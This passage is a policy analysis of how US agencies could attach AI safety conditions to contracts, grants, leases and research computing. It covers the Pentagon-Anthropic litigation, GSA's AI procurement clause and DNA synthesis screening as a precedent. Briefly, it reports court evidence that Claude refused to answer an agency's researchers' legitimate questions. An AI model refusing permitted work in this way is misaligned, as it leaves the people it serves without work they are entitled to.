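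Courts have been skeptical when a president used contracts to set policy for whole companies. In 2021 President Biden required federal contractors to have their workers vaccinated against COVID-19, relying on a law about economical and efficient purchasing. Three federal appeals courts found that he had probably exceeded his authority. A rule covering every model a company releases would invite the same objection, because it would regulate products the government hadn't bought or funded.

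Congress could solve this with a short clause in a spending law, as it did with the Solomon Amendment. Only Congress could create fines for breaking the rule or extend it to companies that take nothing from the government.

### New conditions on research grants

In 2025 the Trump administration changed the terms of many research grants, and universities and researchers sued. Three cases from 2025 and early 2026 bear on how much an agency can change grant terms.

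In February 2025 NIH announced that it would limit overhead payments, which cover costs such as buildings and administration, to 15 percent on top of each grant, including existing ones. Universities and a group of states won a court order blocking the change, and a federal appeals court upheld the order in January 2026. Congress had used NIH's annual spending law to forbid such changes since 2018, so the new administration couldn't rewrite the terms without Congress.

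In April 2025 Harvard refused government demands that included changes to its hiring, admissions and governance. The government then froze more than $2 billion in research money. That September Judge Allison Burroughs ruled that the freeze was illegal retaliation for speech, and that the government had skipped steps civil rights law requires before cutting off funds. The government appealed. The demands had little to do with the medical research the grants paid for, so Harvard had an easier case than a laboratory user who refused a safety test would have.

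NIH also ended grants on subjects such as diversity and gender identity. A judge ordered it to restore them, but in August 2025 the Supreme Court let NIH stop paying while the case continued. A majority thought that claims for grant money probably belonged in the Court of Federal Claims, which hears money claims against the government. A different majority left in place the ruling against the policy behind the cuts. A recipient may therefore have to challenge a policy in one court and seek the money in another. Having to sue in two courts makes the penalty for breaking a safety condition faster and more credible, whether or not a court later finds the penalty illegal.

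### The Defense Department and Anthropic

According to the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), US defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024 on terms that banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic couldn't see how the military used Claude. With these limits in place, the Defense Department gave Anthropic a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million.

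That fall the department told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses." Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough to control weapons by itself, and that existing surveillance law did not anticipate what AI can do. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. He said that if it refused, he would either declare it a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act, which might let the government compel it to supply Claude without the limits. The court noted that the threats contradicted each other, since a company can't easily be both a danger to national security and essential to it.

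Anthropic refused. On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, giving some up to six months to phase it out, and Hegseth barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. He made the formal designation on March 3. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns, and the company feared losing billions of dollars in 2026 revenue.

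The dispute over weapons and surveillance also interrupted some of Anthropic's work with DOE. NNSA, the agency best able to judge whether a model gives away nuclear secrets, had helped Anthropic build its nuclear weapons filter. It told its teams to pause NNSA-funded work that used Anthropic's AI and sent the company stop-work orders. The court's account doesn't identify the projects. A preliminary injunction on March 26 blocked the government's measures, and by October Anthropic was among the companies pledging support to the Genesis Mission, so the break seems to have been temporary.

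On August 27 the court ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. It found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism and hadn't given it a chance to respond first. It also found that Hegseth had misused the statute, which concerns sabotage by an "adversary" and covers only certain sensitive systems. The department could choose another supplier, but it couldn't make its contractors give up all business with Anthropic. A DOE rule covering every model a partner releases could fail for a similar reason if DOE based it on a narrower statute.

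Hegseth had also used a second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, and Anthropic lost that case in the federal appeals court in Washington on September 25, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the law covers the risk that "any person" might interfere with a system, and that the majority didn't think the person had to be hostile. The majority also concluded that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's advocacy.

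Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the evidence included a case in which Claude refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency. The California court had treated what appears to be the same episode as minor, because the agency was using the ordinary commercial version and Anthropic had worked to fix the problem. The dissenting judge thought the second law, like the first, required malicious intent.

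Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. It argues that the decision lets the government punish companies for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on November 18. The court had not decided two days later, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse 2026) predicted that the court would agree to a rehearing. The exclusion from defense contracts stands in the meantime. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer 2026) notes that the government needed to win only one of the two cases to create risks for every contractor that relies on Claude.

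An administration that wanted safer AI could rely on the same ruling. If the Defense Department required its AI suppliers to test every model before release, a supplier could hardly claim that refusing was protected speech. The department might also call an untested model a supply chain risk. The law gives the government a strong position in disputes over contract terms, whether those terms make AI safer or more dangerous.

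### The government's standard clause for buying AI

On March 6, 2026, a week after the President's order, the General Services Administration (GSA) published a draft clause for AI purchases in *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). GSA negotiates contracts that many federal agencies use. Mondaq's *GSA's New AI Clause* (2026) explains that the clause would have let the government use a company's AI "for any lawful Government purpose" and barred the AI from refusing requests because of the company's "discretionary policies." This would have turned the Pentagon's demand to Anthropic into a standard term for every AI supplier.

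Companies objected, and GSA's June draft dropped the license for any lawful purpose, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The final clause took effect on October 19. It applies when a language model is a "material feature" of what the government is buying and handles government data directly, and it doesn't cover tools that a contractor uses only in its own back office (Mondaq, *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements*, 2026).

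The main duties, as FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* and MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* describe them, are as follows:

- The supplier must make reasonable efforts to ensure that the model answers factual questions accurately and acknowledges uncertainty.
- The model must come with commercially reasonable ways for people to oversee it and intervene, and with a record of the steps it takes.
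- The government may run automated tests for bias, truthfulness, safety and any other factor it chooses, and may suspend the model at any time.
- The supplier must report security incidents that may affect government data, and material violations that it knows of, within 72 hours.
- The supplier can't train models on government data without permission, and must disclose changes made to a model for a foreign government.

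Most of these are security conditions, but the oversight and testing terms could also make AI safer. The tests could matter beyond government offices, because agencies often buy much the same model that the public uses. But the clause doesn't define "safety," so one administration could test whether a model helps people make weapons, and the next could test whether it refuses too many military requests.

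### The White House accord

President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House accord on September 29, 2026. Its promises of internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee concern how each company runs itself, so they could affect work that doesn't involve a federal laboratory.

The accord gives signatories no benefit that the government could withdraw. A signatory that dismissed its auditor would keep its federal contracts, computing time and laboratory partnerships, unless an agency had made the promise a term of one of those agreements. Trump has called the accord morally binding. It could have some indirect legal force, because the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive their customers. A company that advertised an audit it had never commissioned would risk such action, but one that openly abandoned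 its promise probably wouldn't.

### Flexible terms or a statute

The best argument for leaving conditions to the executive branch is that AI changes faster than Congress legislates. GSA's March draft would have covered a contractor that merely used an AI coding assistant, and GSA corrected this within months. If Congress had written the same mistake into law, it might have lasted for years. Agencies can also update a classified test soon after they learn of a new way to attack computer systems, without revealing the method in a public bill. And Congress may not act at all, as it still hasn't made NAIRR permanent.

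Flexible terms are also easy to abandon. President Biden's order on federal land for data centers lasted six months, and DOE never signed a lease under it. GSA adopted its clause as a "class deviation," an exception to its own purchasing rules that it can rescind, though it plans to issue a formal rule after public comment. A company has little reason to build a testing team for a term that may not outlast the next election.

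A statute can also protect companies and universities from misuse of a condition. NIH couldn't cut overhead payments because Congress had forbidden it, and the Defense Department lost in California partly because Congress had limited one of the laws at issue to adversaries. Anthropic lost in Washington under a more broadly worded law. A future AI statute would therefore need to define what counts as a failure to cooperate, and require notice and a hearing before an agency withdraws a benefit.

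Legislation has limits too. Congress could require CAISI to test every model from a laboratory partner, but a hostile administration could leave the center without enough staff to do it. Congress could also write a bad condition into law, such as the "any lawful Government purpose" term, which would then be much harder to remove. A condition can sometimes last without a statute. The NIH Guidelines have survived for 50 years, partly because universities had built committees around them and scientists mostly accepted them.

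Congress could set in statute the duty to test, the body that does the testing and the grounds for ending a company's access, and let CAISI and DOE choose the tests and revise them as models improve. The agencies could then add a test for a newly discovered biological risk within weeks, but a new administration couldn't drop testing altogether or exclude a company because its chief executive had criticized the President.

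## Which kinds of condition would a frontier developer accept?

A frontier developer would probably accept a safety condition that doesn't slow its releases and requires tests it already allows. It would probably refuse to delay its models in return for computing time, because even a short delay can cost more than the computing time is worth. Agencies can also act without the developers' consent by telling the researchers they fund which companies' models to use, much as the government now tells them where to buy synthetic DNA.

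### What a delay costs

A company accepts a condition when the benefit is worth more to it than the burden of complying. If it can buy the same thing elsewhere, the benefit is worth no more than the price it would pay there. The burden includes staff time, the disclosure of trade secrets and the risk that a later administration will tighten the terms. For a frontier developer, the largest burden may well be a delayed release.

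Reuters reported in August 2026, citing an unnamed source, that Anthropic's revenue had reached a rate of more than $65 billion a year, or about $1.25 billion a week. To compare a delay with a grant of computing time, suppose that:

- each week of delay costs the company 5 percent of a week's revenue, because it keeps selling its existing models in the meantime
- renting one H100-equivalent costs $2 an hour
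- Lux supplies 10,000 H100-equivalents around the clock

The 5 percent and the $2 are assumptions. Under them, a week's delay costs about $62 million and a year on the whole of Lux is worth about $175 million. The smallest block of time that OLCF sells on the machine would be worth about $9 million, which is less than the cost of a week's delay. The next table varies the 5 percent.

| Share of revenue lost during the delay | Cost of one week | Cost of 30 days | Time on all of Lux worth as much as one week's delay |
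|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | $12.5 million | $54 million | 26 days |
| 5 percent | $62.5 million | $268 million | 130 days |
| 10 percent | $125 million | $536 million | 260 days |
| 20 percent | $250 million | $1.07 billion | 521 days |

The true share could be close to zero for a minor update, or exceed 20 percent if a rival launched first and customers switched for good. The cost also recurs with every release, while a grant of time on Lux is a one-time benefit. A developer that lost a week on each of six models a year would lose $375 million at 5 percent. A tenth of Solstice for a year would be worth about $440 million at the same rental price, so DOE may be able to offset the loss from a modest delay once it has that machine.

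Money doesn't always determine whether a developer accepts a condition. Anthropic refused the Defense Department's terms even though it feared losing billions in revenue. A company may also accept a costly condition in the hope of avoiding a stricter law.

### A rule for the whole company

Under an NIH-style term, a company that took computing time from an agency would have to follow safety rules in all its AI work, whoever paid for it. Universities and some start-ups would sign because they need the computing time. A frontier developer would risk delaying every model it makes, and would want hundreds of millions of dollars a year in return. The term with the broadest scope would therefore not bind the companies it was meant for.

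If an agency tried this without a statute, a court might also read the term narrowly. National Law Review's *Plaintiffs Voluntarily Dismiss Challenge to EO 14398* (2026) describes a dispute over a clause that President Trump ordered into federal contracts. The clause bars contractors from treating people differently by race in diversity programs. In October 2026 Judge Adam Abelson declined to block it, partly because it applied only to work done under the contract containing it. He also said that punishing a contractor for conduct or speech outside the contract "may well be unconstitutional retaliation," and the government's lawyer acknowledged the point.

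The case concerned discrimination, and the ruling was a preliminary one by a single trial judge. The plaintiffs dropped their challenge two weeks later. Still, a term covering every chatbot a company sells would reach much further beyond the contract than the clause that survived.

### A standard for companies on funded teams

DOE could admit a company to a Genesis Mission team only if the company met a safety standard for its frontier models, such as publishing a safety plan and testing each model before release. Large teams had to include a company, so scientists would have a reason to look for one that qualified. DOE could spare small firms by applying the standard only to companies that train models above a certain size.

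Whether a frontier developer would agree depends on the standard. If DOE accepted the safety plan that California already requires, the developer would have to do little more than fill out a form. The government would gain a federal penalty for breaking the plan and some protection if Congress overrode the state law. If DOE also wanted a week of independent testing that delayed the release, the cost in the example would be about four times the largest award, which is $16 million shared by the whole team.

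The developer can also easily avoid the conditions by declining to join the team and selling its model to the team's scientists at the ordinary price. The project would then use the same model without any commitment from the developer.

### Testing in return for early access

Frontier developers would accept pre-release testing in its present form, since five of the largest have already agreed to it. The developer gives CAISI or a national laboratory a model before release, and the government's experts tell the company what they find.

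It might stop passing if the government asked for more time. The order of June 2026 asks for up to 30 days with some models. In the example, those days would cost the company $268 million if they came after it had finished its own work, but might cost almost nothing if they overlapped with its final round of testing. An agreement could limit the cost by giving the testers an early version and letting the company release on an agreed date, whether or not the testers had finished. Companies would find this much easier to sign, but the testers might run out of time on the models that need the most work.

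The main objection is that the government would hurt itself by refusing to test.

### Terms in a lease

A lease on federal land could require the owner of a data center to rent only to AI companies that have a testing agreement with CAISI. The lease would bind the owner directly and the AI companies through their contracts with the owner.

Under the acceptance test, federal land at market rent is worth little to a developer unless it gets a site running sooner, which is worth a lot. A 1-gigawatt site with 1.2 million H100-equivalents would supply about $1.8 billion of computing a month at $2 an hour for each, before subtracting the cost of chips and electricity. If federal land got such a site running a month sooner and the company kept even a tenth of that as profit, the gain would offset the loss from nearly three weeks of delayed releases.

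DOE's current offers don't promise that month, so the objection to lease terms is practical, because the government would first have to supply power or permits sooner than a company could get them elsewhere.

### A rule for researchers

NSF, NIH or DOE could require the researchers they fund to use only models whose developers meet a safety standard, without asking the developers to sign anything. A developer that ignored the standard would lose those customers. The federal government has used this method for synthetic DNA since 2024, and its experience shows how such a rule can work and how long it can take.

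Laboratories order DNA by sending a sequence as a text file to a company, which makes the molecule and posts it. In 2002 scientists showed that they could build poliovirus this way, according to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026). Private groups responded by writing software that compares orders with the genes of dangerous organisms. The US government issued its first guidance in 2010 and revised it in 2023, but suppliers remained free to ignore it.

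Many suppliers screened anyway, and an industry consortium set common standards. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) explains that one purpose was to stop buyers from trying one company after another until they found one that didn't screen.

President Biden's 2023 order on AI turned the advice into a funding condition. In a document quoted in the news article *US launches new controls to guard against AI*, the White House predicted that this would create "powerful incentives" to screen. Its science office (OSTP) published the *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* on April 29, 2024. According to *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a summary by the federal health agency ASPR, anyone with federal money for life sciences research could buy synthetic DNA or RNA, or a benchtop machine that makes them, only from companies that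 complied with the framework.

The purchasing rule was due to begin on April 26, 2025. NSF and DOE were among the funders involved, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US*. The agencies that run most public computing have therefore already dealt with a rule of this kind.

*A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* describes the two stages OSTP planned. At first, suppliers would check sequences of at least 200 nucleotides (the "letters" of DNA) against government lists of dangerous agents. From October 13, 2026, they would check sequences as short as 50 nucleotides, look for genes that make an organism toxic or infectious even if the organism isn't on a list, and watch for short pieces that a buyer could join together.

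#### The 2025 order and its replacement

President Trump's May 2025 order on biological research told OSTP to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. The replacement came 15 months late, and in the meantime it was hard to know which rules applied. Epstein and colleagues describe the funding requirement as countermanded, while *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* treats the framework as remaining in place until OSTP revised it. Ram (2026) reports in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that eleven days before the second stage was due, the government still hadn't issued its promised guidance on how to carry it out.

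The White House finally issued a new policy on November 5, 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* (2026), an analysis by the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, reports that it will take full effect in October 2027. An order will then work as follows:

1. A federally funded laboratory chooses a supplier that holds a certificate under the policy.
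2. The supplier confirms who the customer is and runs any order of 50 nucleotides or more through screening software that NIST has verified.
3. If the software flags the order, its operator reports it to federal authorities such as the FBI. The supplier also reports any concern it can't resolve.
4. The supplier keeps its records for at least eight years.

Benchtop machines must refuse any job that verified software hasn't authorized, except for limited offline use under conditions NIST has checked. NIST will also try to get dangerous orders past the suppliers and their software. The 2024 framework relied largely on suppliers' own statements of compliance. Violators face the penalties in the 2025 order on biological research, including a funding ban of up to five years.

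According to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese newspaper's account of a report in *Science*, the Stanford bioengineer Drew Endy called the move from voluntary screening to verification real progress. But he doubted that NIST would get enough money to do so much work in so little time. Kevin Esvelt of MIT pointed out that a terrorist could order pieces of DNA shorter than 50 nucleotides from several suppliers and assemble them. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins noted that the rules for benchtop machines cover only new ones, and that the policy merely encourages manufacturers to buy back or exchange old ones.

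The policy doesn't cover privately funded buyers, so a supplier that sells only to them has little reason to pay for screening. The funding condition still has a lot of force, because a supplier that fails to qualify gives up most of its home market. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* estimates that federally funded organizations make up roughly three-quarters of the American customers for synthetic DNA.

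#### Applying the rule to AI models

An AI developer would lose a much smaller share of its customers. If 200,000 federally funded researchers each spent $1,000 a year on one company's models, the total would be $200 million, or 0.3 percent of $65 billion. That would offset about three weeks of delay a year in the earlier example, and fewer after subtracting the cost of running the models. A developer might accept a light standard for that money, but not one that delayed every release by a month.

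The rule would have one advantage over its precedent, because an AI developer that tests a model for scientists also tests the model its other customers use, whereas a DNA supplier can screen orders from federally funded laboratories and skip the rest. Agencies would have to apply the standard to the underlying model to stop a company from qualifying with a special research edition.

This condition is also easier to defend legally than a rule covering the whole company, because it concerns only what researchers use in government-funded work. GSA's clause already sets terms for the models that agencies buy, and this condition would extend similar terms to grantees.

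The best reason to hesitate over these conditions is that scientists would bear much of the burden. If the most capable model didn't qualify, a cancer researcher would have to use a weaker one, while the developer would lose very little. Safety researchers often need to study models that would fail a safety standard, so they would need an exemption. Researchers also use models that anyone can download, whose developers may have no interest in applying for American approval.

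Agencies would also struggle to check compliance. DNA suppliers keep records, but a researcher can ask a chatbot for help on a personal phone. A university's purchasing office could check the university's subscriptions but would miss any chatbot use outside them.

### How the designs compare

The table scores each design on the four features of a binding condition. The scores are judgments and apply to a frontier developer. A university would score much higher on dependence.

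| Design | Dependence | Reach | Checking | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule for the whole company | Weak: it has far more computing than the agency offers | Strong: all its models | Medium: testers would need access to work the agency doesn't fund | Weak: it loses a small resource |
| Standard for funded teams | Weak: awards are small next to its revenue | Medium: all its frontier models, but only if it joins | Medium: DOE can compare a published plan with what the company does | Weak: it can still sell to the team |
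| Testing before release | Medium: only the government can supply the nuclear tests | Medium: its main products, but it chooses whether to submit them | Strong: government experts run the tests | Weak: the government wouldn't want to stop |
| Lease terms | Weak now, medium if the land came with faster power | Medium: models at the site | Medium: CAISI can confirm an agreement, but the owner can't inspect the models | Medium: DOE can refuse new subleases |
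| Rule for researchers | Weak: a small share of sales | Strong: the same model goes to everyone | Medium: the government can test the model but not see all its users | Medium: it loses customers, possibly to a rival |

None of the designs scores well on dependence, so none could force a frontier developer to do something expensive. But two of them would work better together. Agencies could define a qualifying developer as one that keeps a testing agreement with CAISI. A company that stopped cooperating would lose its publicly funded users, and CAISI could still test the public versions of its models. This would add the penalty that a testing agreement lacks, without requiring the government to stop looking for dangers.

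Staying in would require little extra from the largest developers, because they already have such agreements. In return for access, agencies would mainly get more reliable testing, since a company would find it harder to skip a test when a competitor was about to launch.

### Careful firms sign and careless ones stay out

A developer that already tests its models for weapons risks gives up little by promising to continue, while one that doesn't would have to hire testers and so has more reason to refuse. Someone who wants help with a weapon could then use models from a developer that refused, leaving the public little safer. DNA screening has the same weakness. Many of the major suppliers screen voluntarily, but a single lax one can defeat the system, according to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*. About a third of the world's suppliers are in China, where an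 American funding rule would not directly apply.

Supporters of mandatory DNA screening reply that a standard can penalize careless suppliers. *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*, an American Enterprise Institute opinion piece, argues that suppliers that meet the standard gain an advantage, while the others lose access to the world's largest market for synthetic DNA. That argument works for DNA because the government's grantees buy so much of it. It is much weaker for AI models, since a developer could lose every federally funded scientist as a customer with little effect on its business.

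Conditions can prepare the way for a law. Voluntary screening gave suppliers software and common standards, and the funding rule is now giving NIST a reason to verify them. Major American synthesis companies have endorsed legislation for the whole domestic market. They have an obvious motive, because they compete with firms that save money by skipping the checks. NTI wants Congress to merge two bipartisan bills into one that covers every supplier, whoever its customers are.

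Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who lead big AI companies, also backed mandatory screening in the June 2026 open letter that GEN published as *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Their support is weak evidence of how they would respond to a mandate on their own companies, because DNA suppliers would pay for the screening. Guidance is also slow to become law. Sixteen years after the first federal guidance on screening, Congress still hasn't required anyone to screen.

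Until Congress acts, agencies could make refusal more visible by publishing the names of the developers that qualify. Hospitals and banks could then use the list when choosing a model, even though the rule wouldn't apply to them. An attacker could still use a model from a developer that isn't on the list.

### Companies could withdraw their donations

Public science now relies on tools that companies can withdraw. If NSF or DOE attached a safety condition to NAIRR or the Genesis Mission, a company could stop donating credits, and a research group that had built its software around that company's model might lose months switching to another.

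The agencies couldn't easily buy replacements for OpenAI's contributions. OpenAI's $200 million pledge to the Genesis Mission equals about 43 percent of what the Senate's draft bill would provide for the mission in fiscal 2027. NSF could more easily replace the $1 million in credits that OpenAI offered to NAIRR.

Agencies can reduce the danger by introducing a condition when an agreement comes up for renewal and asking donors to let existing projects finish. They could also give laboratories time to change models, just as the DNA policy phases in its requirements over 340 days. Before announcing a condition, an agency should find at least two developers that will accept it, so that scientists have an alternative and a company that leaves loses its users to a rival.

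A rule for researchers weakens a developer's threat to stop donating models, because it covers paid models as well as donated ones. A company that ended its donations in protest would still have to meet the standard to keep selling to federally funded scientists. But if all the major developers refused together, the agency would probably give way rather than let research suffer.

A donor can also withdraw for reasons unrelated to safety, such as a shortage of chips. Notice periods and a second supplier are therefore worth having even if nobody adds a safety condition.

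### Proposals from researchers

The most direct recent support for using the government's buying power comes from biosecurity. Hopkins recommends federal purchasing requirements for synthetic DNA, along with a larger industry of independent screening firms. She suggests that American rules on market access could spread screening abroad through commercial incentives rather than diplomacy. An AI version would need private testing firms that developers could hire when CAISI was too busy. She also warns of regulatory capture, and a testing firm that depends on a few large developers for its income would clearly be at risk.

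*Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) treats NAIRR and its European counterpart as shared resources that their users could help govern. It draws on political scientist Elinor Ostrom's studies of fisheries, forests and irrigation systems that communities had managed for generations. In the ones that lasted, users could help change the rules, monitors answered to the users, and penalties grew with the seriousness of the offense.

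NAIRR could apply this by warning a team that skipped a misuse test, then pausing its account, and barring the team only if it persisted. A small first penalty is easier to impose than one that ends a thesis project. The approach suits universities that need the machines, but it gives NAIRR much less leverage over a frontier developer, which contributes to the pool and uses little of it.

An agency also has to be able to check whether a developer has met its conditions. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) lists reliable evaluations, proof of a model's properties and ways to verify what a computer is being used for among the unsolved problems. This is a reason to prefer conditions that require a specific action, such as giving testers a model by a certain date, over a promise that the model is safe.

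On computing, Sastry and colleagues discuss how governments could steer resources toward beneficial uses of AI. One idea is a joint AI "megaproject." If it were state-owned, the government could set safety rules as the owner. They also propose safeguards against overreach, such as exempting small-scale computing and periodically reviewing the controls.

The exemption for small-scale computing would cover almost every NAIRR project. But the same paper warns that narrow models trained with little computing can have dangerous capabilities, which is another reason to base a NAIRR condition on a project's data and purpose instead of its size.
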